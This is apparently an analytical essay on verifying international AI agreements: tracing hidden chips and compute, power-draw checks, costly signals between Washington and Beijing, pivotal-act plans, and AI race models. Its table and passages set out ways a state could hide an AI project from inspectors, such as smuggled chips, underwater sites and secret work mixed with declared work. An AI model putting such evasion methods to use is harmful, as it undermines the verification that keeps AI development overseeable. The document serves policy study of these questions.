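Some people doubt that better monitoring would help much. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (August 2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations it has detected because it wants to protect the negotiations. The quiet handling of Pasechnik's revelations fits this argument, though Washington had publicly accused Moscow over Sverdlovsk.

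### What outsiders can see of an AI project

AI combines features of several of these cases. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and how deeply both sectors rely on it. AI seems hard to control on both counts, because inspectors would have to look closely to tell the uses apart and would see a great deal in the process. But the largest projects need a lot of equipment, which makes them harder to hide.

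| What a hidden project needs | How others might notice | How it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, factory inspections | Smuggling, chips listed as scrapped |
| Electricity | Grid records, heat | Private generators, many small sites |
| Buildings | Satellites, suppliers' records | Underground or underwater sites |
| Staff | Defectors, leaks, spies | Cover jobs, false names |
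| Better algorithms | Almost nothing, apart from people | Not publishing |
| Time on declared chips | Power readings, repeating some of the work | Mixing secret work with declared work |

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that investigators could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips ever made to the companies that own them. They could probably trace all but about a million of the rest, which would roughly cap the size of any hidden cluster. The paper concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be difficult but not impossible.

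A cluster of that size needs about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In 2023 the world had only about 500 data centers that used more than 10 megawatts, so inspectors would have a fairly short list to check. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers are powerful enough to supply such a cluster off the grid. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so after three years the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts.

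A state could also hide a data center underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way, though only under demanding conditions. Inspectors would have the best chance of catching it during construction, because few factories make the pressure vessels and few ships lay the power cables. Once the data center was running, its heat would be hard to detect except in shallow or calm water, so inspectors would have to listen for the data center instead.

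Even after inspectors find the chips, they still have to work out what the chips are doing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) estimated how much secret work could go unnoticed on declared chips if inspectors measured their electricity use. The estimate fell by about 43 percent when inspectors could assume that the secret work used the number formats developers normally train with. Repeating the declared work as a check cut the original estimate by about 70 percent.

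Algorithms are even harder to control. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. If that continued, a secret cluster could do eight times as much after two years without any new chips. This is also a problem for MIRI's treaty, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s running at a third of their top speed would pass that limit in about five weeks, and a site with a thousand chips is much easier to hide than one with a hundred thousand.

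### Proposals for finding hidden projects

The proposals of 2025 and 2026 mostly combine several weak methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, including satellite images, suppliers' records, cameras in declared data centers and inspections of suspect sites. It says inspectors would still struggle to find a well-hidden data center with good security. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, some of them aimed at secret projects.

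Governments could do some of this without permission. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own means of monitoring other countries' AI computing. They have some way to go. Two independent estimates put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the analysts trusted this only to within a factor of ten, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

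The most detailed plan is the "verified slowdown" in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al., July 2026). *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how it would start. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would publish their purchases and sales, and within a year investigators would account for every company holding more than about 2,800. They would fail to trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because of smugglers and scrapped chips. Satellite images would later reveal half of the missing chips, and both governments would offer money and amnesty to anyone who reported the others. New monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a data center, according to a summary of a Kokotajlo interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

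### How long a secret project could last

These proposals cover the possible size of a secret project in much more detail than how long it would go unnoticed. According to a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI 2040 team estimated that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before any later discoveries. Running that many H100s would take about 2,000 megawatts, or fifteen sites of the size that *How to Catch a GPU* considers difficult to conceal.

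Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that a hidden project of roughly this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found that hard to believe, because without a deal, developers in the same scenario reach superintelligence within a couple of years. The difference is mostly due to computing power. In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open research has about 100 million, or 200 times as many. If research speed rose with the square root of computing power, the secret project would need about 14 years to do one year of the open projects' work.

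The table uses invented rates to show how much a project's chance of staying secret for ten years or more depends on its chance of being discovered in any one year.

| Chance of discovery each year | Still secret after 2 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 60% |
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

About 15 years passed between the founding of the Soviet program Biopreparat and Pasechnik's defection, which would suggest a detection rate of about 7 percent a year. One case can't establish a rate, though, and suspicions had been growing since Sverdlovsk. A large AI project also needs much more equipment than a germ laboratory. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the AI 2040 team puts the chance that a secret project both stays hidden and moves fast enough at under 10 percent.

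Defectors might be harder to find this time. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom could have talked, but a program whose AI systems do their own research would need far fewer. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more valuable because AI will flood the world with false information. They could therefore become scarcer as their value rises. People still talk about secret projects, however. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), Reuters revealed in December 2025 that former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had been working in China under false names on a machine for making advanced chips.

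New algorithms could shorten the ten years. The AI 2040 plan makes most research public, so a secret project could read it too. The plan therefore aims for progress to come mainly from more computing power, which a secret project can't copy. A commenter on *AI 2040* raised a harder case, in which researchers discover an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then run it on computers that no inspector would notice. A secret project would also benefit from starting late, because it would begin with better AI.

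### Would governments accept the inspections?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan requires more trust than its supporters admit. Each government would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. He notes that, according to the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet and work on some has not started.

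Coe and Vaynman identified the worry about spying. Vaynman said in a Belfer Center seminar on new technology, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, that information confirming compliance can also reveal other capabilities or targets. A complete list of China's data centers, for example, could also be used to choose bombing targets. The AI 2040 plan tries to expose both sides to equal danger. China would build new data centers in Canada, where American forces could seize them, and America would build some in Mongolia, within China's reach. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. Each country would risk its computers, which is easier to accept than risking the weapons that protect it.

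Nobody can say objectively how much uncertainty is acceptable. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. An essay in War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators gave up on a full ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

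Agreements can also end. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of its last nuclear treaty with the United States in 2023. A government that expects an agreement to end would have reason to keep a small secret program as insurance, even if it had no plan to use it.

### Hiding from each plan

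An announced pivotal act would give a rival the strongest reason to hide, because it would want to protect the chips the announcer had promised to destroy, and every fact the rival disclosed would help the announcer attack. In the earlier example, if this made each inspected site five times as dangerous to reveal, the rival would lose 30 from inspections instead of 6, far more than it could save by arming less. So the announcement could also ruin the chances of a treaty like MIRI's, if rivals thought the announcer might use the inspectors' lists to carry out the act.

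Rivals would expect secrecy on both sides, because the announcer would have to conceal how close it was to its goal. A rival that could not see the project would have to guess, as Soviet officials did about the Americans, and would have more reason to assume the worst. The announcer would find it hard to tolerate covert racing, since a pivotal act fails if it misses one serious project. A rival could not hide from machines able to find every chip on Earth, but it has no way to know that such machines will work.

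Rivals who received defensive services would have less to hide, because they could keep their chips. But a government might still secretly keep the weapons that the defenses were meant to neutralize, or a research project in case the defenses failed. A one-sided buildup with no inspections could repeat much of what happened with Biopreparat. Its builders would be inventing attacks in secret in order to test defenses, and the Soviet Union also claimed to be doing defensive research. Rivals would easily believe that the builders were cheating, and could use that belief to justify their own secret work.

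If the great powers built the defenses together and inspected each other, a little cheating would do less harm. Defenses backed by 99 percent of the world's computing power could probably handle most of what the other 1 percent could produce, so inspectors would not have to find every hidden chip. The exceptions are engineered diseases, which a small laboratory could make, and the efficient algorithm that both governments could run in secret. The joint version of the defensive plan is therefore the least likely to provoke covert racing, provided that inspectors can work without revealing too many targets.

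## What could make a defensive buildup credible

Great powers that build their defenses together have less reason to hide things from each other, but one of them has to go first, and the others will wonder about its motives. On December 1, 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, tried to reassure Beijing. "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China," he told an audience in Washington, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He added that the United States still insisted on a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Colby may have been sincere, but an official who did want to strangle China would have said the same thing, so Chinese officials could not tell from his statement whether he was.

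In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd argued that a state can win trust with costly signals, meaning actions that a state with hostile aims would not imitate because it would lose too much. Charles Glaser had suggested in the 1990s that states could send such signals through their choice of weapons. A state could agree to limit its offensive forces, switch to defensive ones without waiting for an agreement, or keep fewer weapons than it seems to need.

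### How far one step can move a rival

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an American builder of AI defenses seeks dominance, and the builder promises never to attack. If a defensive builder and a domination-seeker would each make that promise with probability 0.9, hearing it gives the officials no reason to change their estimate. The chance that the builder seeks dominance and makes the promise is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, the chance that it makes the promise at all is 0.9, and 0.27 / 0.9 = 0.3.

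Now suppose the builder lets Chinese inspectors live beside its interceptor factories. A defensive builder would do this with probability 0.9, and a domination-seeker with probability 0.3. The officials' belief falls to

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.72 = 12.5 percent.

Declining the step also gives rivals evidence of intent, because a domination-seeker declines with probability 0.7 and a defensive builder with probability 0.1. After a refusal, a rival's belief that the builder seeks domination rises from 30 percent to 75 percent (0.21 / 0.28).

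These changes affect how much risk of war a rival would accept. In the earlier sabotage example, a rival would accept about a 0.7 percent risk to delay a modest defensive buildup and about a 31 percent risk to delay a pivotal act. This table uses the same invented figures to show the risks a rival would accept if it didn't know which of the two it faced.

| What the builder did | Belief that it seeks dominance | Risk of war worth running to delay it |
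|---|---|---|
| Took the costly step | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| Only made a promise | 30% | 2.7% |
| Declined the step | 75% | 11% |

A step can make a defensive buildup credible if a state seeking domination would lose more by taking it than a state building for defense would. Suppose either kind of state would gain 20 from winning its rival's trust. Both would take a step that lost them 5, and neither would take one that lost them 30. But if the defensive state would lose 5 and the domination-seeker 40, only the defensive state would take the step, so taking it would show the rival which kind of state it is. The step must also be small enough for the defensive state to risk, since it doesn't trust its rival either.

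Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. The Soviet Union could defend itself without those units but would have needed them to invade West Germany.

Such a signal is evidence only of what a government wants now, and the next government may want something else. This is Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce. Steps that take years to undo help, because a country that has scrapped its tanks needs time to replace them even if its leaders change their minds.

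### What a builder could offer

A cap on total computing power is a poor signal of defensive intent. Drexler's defenses would need huge factories and powerful AI to design them, so a cap would hurt a defensive builder about as much as one seeking domination. A cap on the lead would work better. For example, a builder could promise never to hold more than one and a half times its rival's computing power. A builder that only wants good defenses would lose fairly little, while one seeking domination would give up the lead it was after. However, the defensive builder would lose some of the margin that Amodei wants for careful work, and the US government is moving in the opposite direction by restricting China's access to chips. A builder could also cheat by hiding chips or relying on better algorithms.

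Inspectors in data centers could tell a rival whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. They would also learn where to aim an attack, so some honest builders would refuse them. Suppose that only half of defensive builders and a tenth of domination-seekers would admit inspectors. Admitting them would lower the rival's belief that the builder seeks domination from 30 percent to about 8 percent, while refusing would raise it to only 44 percent. Under these assumptions, a refusal is only a weak sign of the potentially hostile intent that Drexler reads into it in *Coercive Cooperation*. A builder could also expel the inspectors later, so inspections would mainly give the rival warning time.

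Structured transparency is meant to keep the list of targets secret. Suppose both governments put their data center records into a system that neither could open alone. A Chinese official could ask whether any American site had run a training job above an agreed size, and get a yes or no without learning where the site was. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists tools for this, including automatic redaction, filters on questions, time windows for access, permissions that require several parties to agree, and limits on how fast people can ask questions. The limits on speed matter because each yes-or-no answer can halve the area where a site might be, so 24 well-chosen answers are enough to pick out one square kilometer of China. A builder could still cheat by leaving a site out of the records.

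Sharing software repairs comes closest to what Kydd describes. A defensive builder loses very little by publishing a repair, since it would fix its own computers anyway, but a builder seeking domination loses a way into its rival's computers. The builder could keep the most useful flaws secret, though the rival can partly check for this by looking for flaws itself. If Chinese engineers found 100 serious flaws and the Americans had already published repairs for 95 of them, the Americans were probably not holding much back. If the Americans had published only 40, they were either hiding flaws or had worse tools than they claimed. The check misses flaws that only American tools can find, which are the ones Beijing would worry about most.

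A rival that is given an interceptor can take it apart and learn how to defeat it, so even a builder whose aims are purely defensive might hesitate to share physical defenses.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state could break a deadlock with a series of small steps. The state would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the other side to respond in kind, while keeping enough weapons to protect itself. President Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he announced the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts, Khrushchev said his country would stop making strategic bombers, and the two countries signed a partial test ban that August. The sequence is encouraging, but negotiators had been working on a test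 ban for years, and the bombers were probably near the end of their production run anyway.

Small steps are weak evidence of defensive intent because a state seeking domination could take them without giving up much. If it would take each step with probability 0.8, and a defensive builder would with probability 0.9, a rival that initially put the chance of a domination plan at 30 percent would need to see about ten steps to lower its estimate to 12 percent. This assumes that a state seeking domination decides afresh each time, but a patient one might take all ten steps and then attack. Frightened governments can still start with small steps, because a state that takes them loses little if it is wrong about its rival.

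Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory can notice things that inspectors miss, such as AI systems designing their successors without human supervision. A developer that admits them gives up some secrecy, and more if it has something to hide. But evaluators see only the projects they have access to, and a government could run a secret one elsewhere. Who chooses the evaluators also matters. American evaluators might reassure a competing American company, but Chinese officials would probably want some say in the choice.

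### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr combined several of these ideas in a strategy he called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, instead of relying on threats, as MAIM does. They could also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would use its new AI capabilities with restraint, so as not to appear intent on subjugating anyone. It would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

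Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. The United States would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI facilities so that nobody could destroy them in a first strike. It would also improve cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure, train the population, and practice running essential services with damaged systems.

Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. A country building up to attack would make much the same pledge not to attack as one building up only for defense. Resilience is more useful because it doesn't depend on believing a rival's promises. A country that can absorb an attack loses less if it has misjudged its rival, so it has less reason to strike first. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when each side knew that the other could still retaliate after a first strike.

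Hiding data centers conflicts with the goal of transparency, since a rival could easily mistake a hidden data center for a secret program. Navies faced a similar problem with submarines. A 1972 American-Soviet agreement limited how many missile submarines each side could have. Each side could count the other's submarines by satellite while they were in the shipyards, and the submarines could still hide at sea. AI developers might likewise declare how many chips they own without revealing where the chips are, although chips are much easier to move unnoticed than submarines.

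Mazarr's advice to avoid falling decisively behind is harder to reconcile with restraint. If both countries invest enough to be sure of keeping up, each will see the other racing. He can accept this because he expects progress to be gradual. A government that expects a sudden jump would find the promises he proposes much less reassuring.

### The American pledges of September 2026

Amodei's September call for a slowdown had three steps, and a company could take only the first alone. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, then the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate across the world. Anthropic committed itself to the first step. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of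 AI development* (2026). Musk's post did not commit his own company to letting evaluators in.

The evaluator pledge could become a costly signal if the evaluators were at work, with access to the most sensitive projects and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval. Even then, it would mostly reassure other American companies and the public, because Anthropic and OpenAI can't make commitments about what the US government does with AI. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, and a company gives up almost nothing by supporting them in public. A company that wanted dominance could support coordination in the hope that its competitors would slow down more than it did.

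On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), so a company with bad intentions would lose nothing by signing. To a foreign government the accord is only a statement, because it limits the companies but not Washington. If a company published an auditor's critical report in full, that would be better evidence.

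### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for AI incidents, but their wording differed. The White House wrote that the next exchange on "Super Intelligence" would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text referred to an exchange on AI "in November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

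Trump undercut the reassurance almost at once. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Either kind of government might agree to a hotline, but one that badly wanted to reassure its rival probably would not have made that remark.

The US and Chinese governments had not settled who would decide what counts as a serious threat, or whether each side could set its own threshold for reporting, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reported that Chinese participants wanted the November talks to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen if a country didn't report one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, pointed out that each government would first have to make its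 own companies report serious incidents, since it can't share information it doesn't have.

An incident channel could prevent accidents even if it reveals little about either side's aims. Huxiu relayed a CNN report that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. If the report is accurate and the boarding had gone ahead, a quick call to Beijing might have helped, whatever each side believed about the other's long-term plans.

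The reporting channel becomes a credible signal only when a government uses it against its own interest. If Washington reported that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese network before China noticed, it would expose its own failure and help China fix the vulnerability. A government that had sent the agent on purpose would be unlikely to report it. Several such reports over a few years would be more convincing than the agreement that set up the channel.

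By November the US and China were both talking and competing. On November 10 Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI without announcing a breakthrough. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rules that week (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

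The chip rules are weak evidence that Washington seeks dominance, because a government with defensive aims that agreed with Amodei would have issued them too. But they make any American offer to share AI defenses harder to believe.

Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting that the US and China had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. In 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements are only statements, but they give each side grounds to complain if the other breaks them.

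Officials had scheduled the promised November exchange for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports up to early December do not make clear whether it took place or what it produced. The dialogue's confirmed results are therefore one meeting in September and a plan for a channel whose rules the two sides still had to write. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel covered by VOA that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought the talks could help build confidence.

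When Colby spoke, more than two months after the first dialogue, neither government had publicly agreed to anything that a state seeking domination would find hard to accept. The two militaries had done somewhat better, holding talks on crisis communications on November 2 and 3 and on unsafe encounters at sea later that month. Officials who already know each other may be less likely to misread an accident, though such meetings don't prove good intentions either.

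### Reassurance from someone planning a pivotal act

An actor that has announced a pivotal act has told its rivals that it intends to shut down their AI projects. It could still try to show that it wants nothing more. The GPU-melting machines Yudkowsky describes would destroy their builders' own GPUs too, and a group that gave up its own chips would look less like a conqueror. But rivals would see this only when their own chips were melting, because the group would need its chips until then.

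Most of the other measures would defeat the plan. A cap on the group's lead would rule out the lead it needs. Inspectors and evaluators would see the preparations, and shared software repairs would close some of the openings the AI might use. Giving rival governments a veto over the act would be a very strong signal, but it would make the act a joint one, closer to Critch's pivotal process or MIRI's treaty.

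An actor secretly planning a pivotal act can pose as a builder of defenses. It could sign accords, join dialogues and publish some repairs without giving up much, but it would resist anything that let others see its most advanced AI or stop it. Rivals should therefore give little weight to those easy steps and a lot to measures that let them see or stop that AI.

Open talk of pivotal acts also makes it harder for honest builders to reassure rivals. If such talk raised Chinese officials' initial belief from 30 to 50 percent, the costly step would lower that belief only to 25 percent, and the builder would need a second such step to lower it to 10 percent.

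A defensive buildup can be made credible, but mainly through measures that nobody has fully adopted yet, such as a limit on the builder's lead over its rivals, resident inspectors and prompt publication of software flaws. Until these measures are in place, rivals have little more evidence than the Soviet Union had when Reagan promised to share his missile shield. A pivotal act can't be made credible in the same way, because the steps that would reassure rivals would also let them prevent it.

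## Whether either plan can be pursued openly

A pivotal act works only if rival projects are still where the developer expects them to be when it acts. Suppose there are ten serious rival projects, and the act fails if even one escapes. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the act succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If an announcement leads rivals to hide spare chips, raising each project's chance of escaping to 10 percent, the act succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. So publicity would hurt the plan even if nobody struck first. Announcing the plan might bring the developer some recruits, or some bargaining power if it would settle for a treaty.

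### The price of keeping quiet

A developer could try to keep the plan secret, but former employees might reveal it and foreign spies would be looking for it. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent each year, a three-year project has about an even chance of staying secret.

Discovering a secret plan may frighten a rival more than an announcement would. The rival does not know how much time it has left and will probably take the secrecy as a sign that the developer expected resistance. An announcement made years in advance would at least give rivals time to argue and bargain. Discovery does not always cause a crisis, though. When Pasechnik revealed the true size of the Soviet germ weapons program in 1989, Britain and the United States protested mostly in private. But that program did not threaten to disarm them, whereas a pivotal act might.

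Rivals can also suspect a plan that does not exist, because a laboratory's silence does not show whether it has a secret plan or has never considered one. Yudkowsky argues in public that whoever is ahead must act, but does not say who that should be or how they should act. A foreign government that takes his argument seriously has to wonder whether each leading laboratory has such a plan.

Secrecy would also shield the plan from criticism. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so hinder robust public debate about the risks. This matters more than usual for an act that nobody can rehearse, because outsiders could not point out a mistake beforehand.

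### How much of a defense to reveal

Builders of defensive services can announce what they are building and why, but the details may help an attacker. Suppose a country can guard five of its ten power stations against drones, and an attacker can hit only one station. If the attacker knows which five are guarded, it hits one of the others and always succeeds. If the country picks the five at random and keeps the choice secret, the attack succeeds half the time.

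The country could still let a rival's inspectors count the five interceptor batteries as they leave the factory. The inspectors would learn how large the defense is and what it can shoot at, but not where the batteries are deployed. But to keep their locations secret, the batteries have to be easy to move, and Jervis thought immobility was the clearest sign of a defensive weapon. Batteries set in concrete would look less threatening, but rivals would soon know where they were.

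Disclosing some defenses barely weakens them. A program with a mathematical proof of security should remain secure even if an enemy reads both the code and the proof. Screening DNA orders is harder to do openly, because a published list of forbidden sequences would show a terrorist which ones to alter.

Drexler notes in *Coercive Cooperation* that uncertainty is sometimes stabilizing, and he calls the reverse of structured transparency "tailored opacity." The phrase leaves open who would decide what to hide. If the builder alone decided, a rival would suspect it of hiding the worst parts. The two governments could instead agree in advance on what to disclose and what to hide. For example, both could disclose how many interceptors they have but hide their locations.

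### Whether planning alone is harmless

Drexler's claim that preparation "need not trigger opposition" applies to studies and informal contacts, not to building defenses. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, these contacts include efforts to win over people who shape strategy in rival governments.

The studies seem mostly harmless. Governments expect each other to plan for many possibilities. A rival would have little to fear from a published study on stopping drones, and could copy it. But the expectation that governments will plan would also excuse a contingency plan for a pivotal act, so the content of the plan must matter too. A defensive study detailed enough to use in a crisis would also describe the attacks it was meant to stop, and the researchers would want to keep that part secret.

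Winning over people in rival governments is more likely to cause trouble. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects understanding to spread through "networks of analysts and advisors" while official policy remains competitive. China's security services could reasonably call this foreign influence and start watching the analysts he is counting on.

The Pugwash conferences are a somewhat encouraging precedent from the Cold War. From 1957 they brought Soviet and Western scientists together for unofficial talks about nuclear weapons. Both sides' governments tolerated the talks, which they knew about and could ask participants to describe. So Drexler's claim seems right about published studies and acknowledged meetings, but doubtful about quiet persuasion.

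### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

Even if a plan provokes nobody, the information that comes with it could make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

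A team that wins safely gets 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake, the other team must be less safe than the leader by slightly more than *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore leave the leader alone only if

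*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*.

At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, the highest it can choose without being overtaken, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can take every precaution. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't lower their safety level in response to a narrow gap.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

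| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. The race is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters less, the race is safer when teams know every team's capability than when each knows only its own. A weak team that can't see its rival cuts corners in case the race is close, while a team that can see its rival may find that it is well ahead and has less reason to.

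The model covers what teams know about each other's capabilities, not their plans. But a credible announcement of a pivotal act also reveals something about capabilities, since it suggests that the announcer thinks the act is within reach. The announcement raises enmity too. A government that expects to lose its chips if a rival wins probably has an enmity close to *e* = 1. Its enmity might even be above 1, meaning that it would prefer a disaster to the rival's success, but Armstrong and colleagues left that case out. A builder who convincingly promised to share defenses would lower enmity. With two teams and *μ* = 2, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the last column from 42 to 23 percent.

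The model leaves out most of what governments would use to manage such a race. Each team chooses its safety level once, and nobody can inspect a rival's precautions, sign an agreement or respond later to a rival that cuts corners. The race also ends when one team wins, so only the winner's precautions matter. In this respect the model resembles a race toward a pivotal act more than a buildup of defenses, in which many projects would continue. The paper presenting the model acknowledges that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and suggests that friendlier teams could agree to be more careful than the model predicts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster would affect every team equally.

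### When rivals are better off knowing

Later models mostly weaken the conclusion that ignorance is safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalized the original model by letting luck affect who wins. In their version, "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60 percent of the time when decisiveness is 2, and 98 percent of the time when it is 20. The original model is the extreme case in which the state with the higher score always wins.

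In one model of a technology race, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when luck has little effect on who wins. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners to win. The first effect is larger when luck matters more. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. However, the American program continued after its leaders learned how little Germany had done.

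If AI systems took over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow quickly, which could make the research highly decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this, and anyone who agrees should worry more about publishing capabilities than someone who expects slow progress and many lucky breaks.

Enmity also affects how a state that is behind behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between great powers, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not deploy a risky technology until it catches up. In related work, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a larger gap between rivals lowers the danger when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Announcing a large lead may therefore calm a friendly competitor but make a hostile one reckless.

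In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a chance of disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms hold back to let safety catch up, and at levels in between, either can happen.

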